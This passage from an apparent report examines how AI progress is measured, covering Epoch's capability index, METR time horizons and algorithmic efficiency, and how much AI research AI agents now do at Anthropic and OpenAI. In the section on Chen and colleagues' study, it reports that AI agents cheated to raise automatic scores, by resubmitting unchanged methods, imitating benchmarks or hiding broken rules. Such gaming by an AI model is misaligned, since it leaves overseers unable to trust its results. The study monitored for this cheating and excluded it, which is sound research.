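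METR's comparison can't distinguish between these cases. METR compared one recent period with one earlier period, which gives a single change in pace, and at least a third period is needed to show whether the pace is still rising. Some indirect evidence supports Cotra's side. METR judged that Anthropic was still progressing at the faster pace in October 2026 and that AI was probably most of the reason. Since a fixed boost wears off, AI's contribution must have grown during the year. But it needs to grow less to hold a doubled pace than to double the pace again.

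Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, responds to the alarm that followed METR's assessment. It defines weak recursion as using a technology to produce better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron. Strong recursion would require a technology that could plan and develop its successor autonomously. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion. It points out that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and that people probably still do most of the specifying.

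This reply is more convincing about control than about speed. People can choose every goal while AI's share of the remaining work grows, and the growth equation has no term for who sets them. The essay accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen.

Whether the acceleration will last depends partly on chips. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, but laboratories have also enormously increased the compute they use to run AI systems for engineering and data generation. If Anthropic's pace has risen because the company keeps buying chips to run these systems, the acceleration depends on money from outside the software feedback loop and will weaken when the purchases slow. If the pace kept rising after the purchases levelled off, they could not be the explanation.

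## How is the pace of AI progress measured?

Researchers measure the pace of AI progress mainly with capability indexes such as Epoch's, with METR's time horizons, and with estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which track how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled depends on the slope of a line through benchmark scores, and that slope can change a great deal depending on which models and dates are chosen. Public data on all developers show that progress sped up in 2024, but they can't reliably distinguish a 1.5-fold speedup from a doubling.

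### How Epoch puts models on one scale

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly everything and later ones pass nearly everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer period by joining easy and hard benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

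$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model one unit better should score 73%, and a model three units better 95%.

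Nobody knows the models' capabilities or the benchmarks' difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The method can work despite the missing scores because models link the benchmarks. If an old model and a middling one have scores on the same easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one have scores on the same hard benchmark, the method can compare the old model with the new one.

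The scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. A point is one twentieth of the gap between those two models. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons. Their fit, converted to index points, implies that a model scoring one point higher can complete tasks that are about 17% longer.

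### How to estimate a change of slope

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but the analysis uses only the 17 that set a new record when they came out. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tested 5,000 possible dates for the break, and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch's headline gives this as 90% faster growth.

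An invented example shows how fragile such a factor can be. The best model in the world scores 100 points, and the record then rises to 108, 116, 127 and 146 after one, two, three and four years. An analyst calculates the pace on each side of a break by dividing the points gained by the years they took:

| Choice | Points a year before the break | Points a year after it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
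| Break after two years | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Break after one year | 8 | 12.7 | 1.6 |
| Break after three years | 9 | 19 | 2.1 |
| Break after two years, without the last model | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |

Moving the break by a year raises the result above a factor of 2, and leaving out a single model lowers it to 1.4.

Epoch AI's method is more robust than this because it uses every record-setting model and estimates the date of the break from the data. To test how much the result depends on particular models, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its dataset and refitted the lines. In 90% of the samples, the speedup factor fell between 1.3 and 3.1, and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines usually fit the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular factor.

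Ho and colleagues had earlier found a factor of 1.95, also with a break in April 2024. When they tested their method on artificial scores, it detected a true doubling with moderate noise within two or three months, but it also found an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases when they simulated steady progress. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right given the false alarms.

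Both analyses assume that the pace changes at a single moment. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions against later models. The upward-bending curves that predicted well are similar over past data but give very different forecasts, so a good fit does little to show whether the pace will keep rising.

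Within the faster period, the index shows no further speed-up before the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose from 142.3 in December 2024, with OpenAI's o1, to 154.0 in November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That is about 13 points a year, slightly below the fitted rate. METR found that Anthropic had sped up from October 2025, but the index data end in December 2025 and so barely cover that period.

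### METR's time horizon

METR tests models on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most of the tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages their successful times. For the others it relies on estimates, mainly from experts. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

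$$\text{probability of success} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of $t$ at which the curve predicts success half of the time), and $\beta$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles Epoch's, but it measures difficulty by how long a person needs to do the task, so the result is in a unit that people understand.

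A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can work unattended. The model usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

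Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR expresses the pace as a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three, which differ mainly in where the trend starts:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Dividing 196 by 89 suggests the pace has risen by a factor of 2.2. But the longer trend includes the recent years, so the ratio doesn't cleanly compare the earlier pace with the recent one. Epoch AI looked for a break in an earlier set of METR's results and found one in October 2024, with an acceleration of only 40%. Ho and colleagues cite a drop in METR's doubling time from seven months to four, a factor of 1.75.

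The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and repaired or removed some faulty ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though it calculated both figures from mostly the same models. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was faster.

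### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has almost none left for the strongest models. Only 31 of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had measured human completion times for only five of those 31 tasks.

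With so few failures, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR had estimated at 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though its performance had improved. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

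Leaving out the tasks METR has published lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The model had done unusually well on a few of these public tasks, which involve making code or models perform better. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Several of these problems inflate the newest models' horizons most. The longest task times are probably too high on average, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by more than most earlier ones. Inflating only the latest horizons makes the trend steeper, which looks like acceleration. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) mentions a similar worry about the speed-up in 2025, because most of the long tasks lack measured human times.

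The difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is about three quarters of a doubling, or a little over two months of progress at the rate since 2024. An error of that size hardly affects the trend over six years, in which horizons have grown thousands of times over, but it is nearly a fifth of the growth in a single year. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* likewise argues that the trend is visible over several years but hidden by noise over shorter periods. A test for two years of progress in one has to work over one of these shorter periods.

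### How researchers infer compute multipliers

Outsiders rarely see the improvements in method that a laboratory finds, so they infer them from the finished models. They estimate how much of the gain in capability came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. An error in the estimated effect of compute therefore also causes an error in the estimated effect of better methods.

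One approach is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute that has reached it. If one model needed 100 units in January and another needs 25 a year later, efficiency has improved fourfold. The measured improvement depends on the level chosen. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains that an easy level makes algorithms look unimportant, because old methods could reach it with slightly more compute. A hard level makes algorithms look responsible for almost everything, because old methods might never have reached it.

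The other approach is to write down an equation for how capability depends on compute. Ho and colleagues use

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is the model's training compute, $k$ is the effect of compute on capability, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. To estimate $k$, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and they found three suitable families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain with compute alone would take $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6 times as much, so they conclude that algorithms became about 6 times as efficient each year.

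The estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on $k$. It would be a factor of about 4 a year with the value from Llama 2, and about 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. Allowing for the other uncertainties, it could be anywhere from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

### From 3 times a year to 60

Estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the standard older estimate, a threefold improvement each year. It covers only pretraining in models from 2012 to 2023, so it omits reasoning models and most of the training after pretraining that now receives so much effort. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who worked on the estimate, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption is clearly false and that the true rate could be much slower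 or faster. His guess for all stages of training is a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper estimates *catch-up* progress, or how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the compute used for the larger one doesn't count towards the smaller one's total.

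*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* fitted a separate line for each of 12 capability levels. The yearly improvement ranged from about 2 times at one level to 30,000 times at another, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57, which the title rounds up. In the discussion of the analysis, a critic argued that the result depended on two models whose developers had made up for poor methods with enormous amounts of compute. Without those two models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also objected that results so far apart show the method to be unreliable, which is harder to answer. The analysis's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

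Acceleration should be measured by comparing the logarithms of these figures, so 60 times a year is only 3.7 times as fast as 3 times a year. The gap is still large enough to cause a false alarm. Someone who took 3 as the old rate and 10 as the present one would conclude that algorithmic progress had become 2.1 times as fast, even if the whole difference came from counting more stages of training.

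### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) challenges that assumption by testing the LSTM, an older design for language models, against the transformer, which replaced it. In a run of $10^{15}$ calculations, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. In a run 30 times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. If the two trends continued to $10^{23}$ calculations, the size of a very large training run, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

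The increase from 6.3 to 26 came from a larger training run, with no change in design. The study attributes most of the total gain to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from using a few old ones at larger scale. A laboratory that bought chips faster would then seem to make faster algorithmic progress, even if its researchers found nothing new. A rate of algorithmic progress would therefore be meaningful only when reported with the scale and the older method used for comparison.

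Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. With 5 units of compute and algorithms of quality 10, capability is 25. Doubling algorithmic quality leaves capability at 25, while doubling compute raises it to 100. In this case, automated researchers could produce better algorithms that would not raise capability until the laboratory bought more chips.

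The evidence for dependence on scale is suggestive but limited. The experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ calculations, so the figure of 20,000 requires extending the trends across five more powers of ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in how performance scales and judged the effect negligible, although it used data from published models instead of controlled experiments. Epoch AI's essay adds that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and that better data would explain this more easily than larger runs would.

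### What the public trend can miss

Laboratories train their models on tasks that a computer can mark, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so scores can rise faster than general ability even without cheating. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the time horizons of leading models in 2025 depended on only 14 tasks of one to four hours, whose topics were public. WeirdML, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not concentrated on in training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

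There is some evidence that the trend extends beyond software. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, even where time horizons were far shorter. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

Public series also leave out unreleased models and date the others by release. Suppose a company finishes two models a year apart, the second 10 points better than the first. It releases the first after eight months and the second after two, so the releases are six months apart. The public record then shows progress of 20 points a year, although the company's actual pace was 10. If the company instead held the second model back for longer, the record could hide a real acceleration. METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by including unreleased models.

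Saturation affects the index as well as the time horizon. The hardest benchmarks are new, and few models do well on them, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. On older benchmarks, faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%, which hides differences between the best models.

It is also unproven that a point at the top of the index represents as much ability as a point lower down. Some evidence supports the scale. Within a family of models, capability rises by roughly equal steps each time training compute is multiplied by the same amount, and the index tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon well. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, repeated its analysis with two other capability scales, and two of its main findings kept the same direction. But an acceleration factor depends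 on the size of the steps as well as their direction. If each point gained since the break represented 20% less ability than an earlier one, 15 points a year would equal only 12 of the old points, and the factor of 1.9 would fall to 1.5.

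## Which parts of AI research can AI systems now do?

AI systems can now do most of the engineering in AI research, and they beat skilled people at some experiments that have a fixed goal and automatic scoring. They do much worse on open-ended questions, where they tend to settle for weak evidence and keep working on a failing approach. People still choose the problems and judge the results at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is unclear how long they will need to.

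### Engineering and well-specified experiments

Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the result must still pass the original correctness checks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

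Speed-ups multiply, so the gap between 52 and 4 is smaller than it looks. Three successive fourfold gains would produce a 64-fold speed-up. The result also depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. If engineers have already removed most of the waste from the company's own training code, the same skill will speed up that code much less. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all do the same task.

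AI systems can now also reproduce published research. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later.

AI companies also report that AI systems now do some of the debugging in their research. OpenAI writes that several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to AI agents, and one team stopped holding sessions. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, when the work would normally take two to three days. Companies choose which examples to publish, but these involve real problems rather than designed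 tests.

### Why high scores stopped ruling anything out

A model that fails a test of one research skill, such as rerunning someone else's experiment, can't fully replace a researcher. But a perfect score is compatible with almost any level of overall ability, because a model that can rerun an experiment may still be unable to choose one worth running.

When Anthropic applied its entry-level threshold to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

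Harder tests would help, but they are expensive to build and may not stay useful for long. Toner and colleagues concluded that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Researchers have since given AI agents whole projects instead of single tasks.

### Whole projects with a score to improve

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic compared the weak supervisor's score with the strong model's score when trained on correct answers, and measured success as the share of that gap closed. For example, if the supervisor scored 60 points and the strong model scored 80 with correct answers, a score of 70 under weak supervision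 would close half the gap.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. However, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of compute. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks,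 and the agent tried again. The agents could build on each other's results, but they never saw the test questions.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

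But the human researchers had only one attempt and could not use a score to improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities, which suggests that succeeding at the first attempt is hard.

The agents' figure is also the best score from roughly 150 methods, while the researchers offered about four ideas per behaviour. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, luck alone would make the top-scoring one look about 8 points better than it was.

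In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the results. This is some evidence that agents don't need people to choose a good direction for them, though both groups of agents first read the same survey of human research.

Agents can also cheat to raise their automatic scores. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid that they had broken a rule. The researchers could detect the cheating partly because they had written the rules in advance, which is much harder to do for an open question.

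### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no automatic score. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables of numbers no longer resembles its training data.

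Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for renting chips, and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without help. They had reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, run hundreds of experiments and written up the results. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

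The agents went wrong after those first ideas. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six ways to detect a change in the data and discarded them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy that is highly non-scientific".

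Having other AI systems review their drafts didn't help the agents much, although the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. The model failed in much the same way, although it found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

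Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These limitations don't make it likely that the papers were good, since the AI reviewers criticised the same weaknesses. The time limit is a better reason for caution. The original authors had spent months on their questions, so six days may be too short even for a competent researcher, though the agents stopped exploring long before time ran out.

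The study is also dated. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat it with newer models such as Claude Opus 5, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research. The best systems inside AI labs may therefore perform better than outside researchers can measure.

Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents in both this study and the one by Chen and colleagues, so the choice of model can't explain the opposite results. The most likely explanation is that only one study gave its agents a trustworthy score. An agent with such a score can try 150 methods and keep whichever works. Without one, it has to judge whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was poor.

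How much this limits AI progress depends on how much of a laboratory's research can be scored reliably. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that breakthroughs come years apart. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much advanced AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of a laboratory's work probably resembles the projects at which agents succeed, because the laboratory can measure, for example, whether a new training method lowers the cost of a model. But someone has to decide which measurements matter and notice when a score no longer reflects how good the model is.

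### Who leads the work inside the laboratories?

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of their real work its researchers hand over to AI. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task after a person makes a high-level request, and the person supervises.

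Claude would be leading if a researcher asked it to find out whether a new data filter helps and then checked its report, whereas the two would be collaborating if the researcher specified the filter, read each result and chose the next experiment.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5. The figures come from an Anthropic index based on internal records, including messages between staff.

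Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Those models might share Claude's blind spots, or accept a confident report as proof that Claude had done most of a task. If the same model rated both months by the same rules, such errors would affect the measured increase less than the level in either month. Claude's share of "led" work can also rise without any improvement in its ability if researchers start checking its work less closely. Still, changing habits alone are unlikely to explain an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months, since researchers would soon return to closer supervision if the results were poor.

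The same release suggests that agents are doing a good deal of safety research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of all computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven work. This is some evidence against the worry that automation will mainly speed up capabilities research. The figures cover only one week, though, and Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of how much a laboratory focuses on safety.

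In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. People still define and direct the system's tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of a research intern sets no pass mark, such as a minimum success rate or a limit on how much help the system may receive.

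OpenAI's figures suggest the system still receives a lot of help. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks lasting several days presumably need more help, since OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Interns need supervision too, so this doesn't contradict the claim, but "automated" somewhat overstates how independently the system works.

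By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A researcher might start four agents on the same problem and use only one of the answers.

OpenAI also reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on both short and longer tasks. Naam interprets the company's data as showing that the length of task its models can complete reliably has not changed. Both can be right if "reliably" means a high enough success rate. Naam cites an 86% success rate on tasks of less than 15 minutes. If reliable means 90%, the models fall short even on those tasks, and they could improve a great deal on longer tasks without any change in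 the length of task they can complete reliably.

### What people still supply

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this may understate their role in planning, because a decision that determines months of work may take one sentence to state and thousands of lines of code to carry out.

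People and AI systems divide work in a similar way outside AI research. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person had more expertise in the subject. But the sessions only record how people chose to use the tool, so they can't show what would have happened if Claude had made the plans.

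Anthropic tested whether Claude models could choose the next step in a research session better than its researchers had. It found 129 moments at which someone had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

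Those were all moments when the person had chosen badly. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. With success rates of 64% and 20%, a model would make better choices than people overall only if people chose badly in more than about two-thirds of cases. Claude's judgement about the next step therefore seems to be improving but still worse than that of Anthropic's researchers. The test does not cover larger choices, such as which problem to work on for a year, which are harder to study because their results take longer to arrive.

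As agents produce more, people have to spend more of their time reviewing. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. AI may be able to take over some of this judging before it can direct a project well. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewers never recommended accepting a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. If those reviewers can recognise good research, laboratories could train agents using their verdicts as the missing score. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers could do this or would have rejected any paper, because neither agent wrote a good one.

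## How much faster do AI systems make researchers?

By October 2026, AI probably made Anthropic's researchers between two and eight times as productive. The range is wide because the best-controlled evidence is old and comes from outside the AI labs, while the newest evidence from inside them is mostly staff opinions about their own work. The amount of code written has risen a lot, but the amount of finished software has risen much less.

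### A trial in which AI slowed people down

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to decide at random who may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) did this for individual tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from public software projects they had worked on for a mean of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not look more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

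Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they had worked about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI also had less room to help because the developers knew their projects extremely well and those projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to smaller or less familiar projects.

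Not every study of older tools found a slowdown. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those using an AI tool that suggests code completions finished 26% more tasks. Both results are now out of date, and METR's developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. METR's finding that developers misjudged their own speed may hold up longer than the slowdown it measured.

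### Why such trials became hard to run

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include no effect.

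METR thinks the real effect was larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine two-hour tasks that AI does not speed up. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, so the developer works 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the long task out, the trial would show no speedup.

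METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving. This supports METR's view that leaving out the most promising tasks lowered the estimate. But 12% is small, so the missing tasks would have to show much larger speed-ups to bring the overall figure close to a factor of 2. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

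### Counting code

Output records avoid this problem because nobody has to work without AI. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson's estimate of 70% to 90% in January 2026. These shares do not show how much more the company produces. Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to write code of very low value.

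In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many total lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The two figures are also somewhat hard to reconcile. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times their entire previous output, yet they now write little by hand. This is partly because the other 20% includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's work that Anthropic's records don't attribute to it. Anthropic also describes the eightfold increase as that of a "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that it is an average. It would be the same if one engineer in ten merged 71 times as much code as before and the other nine saw no change.

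### How much of the extra output comes from AI?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

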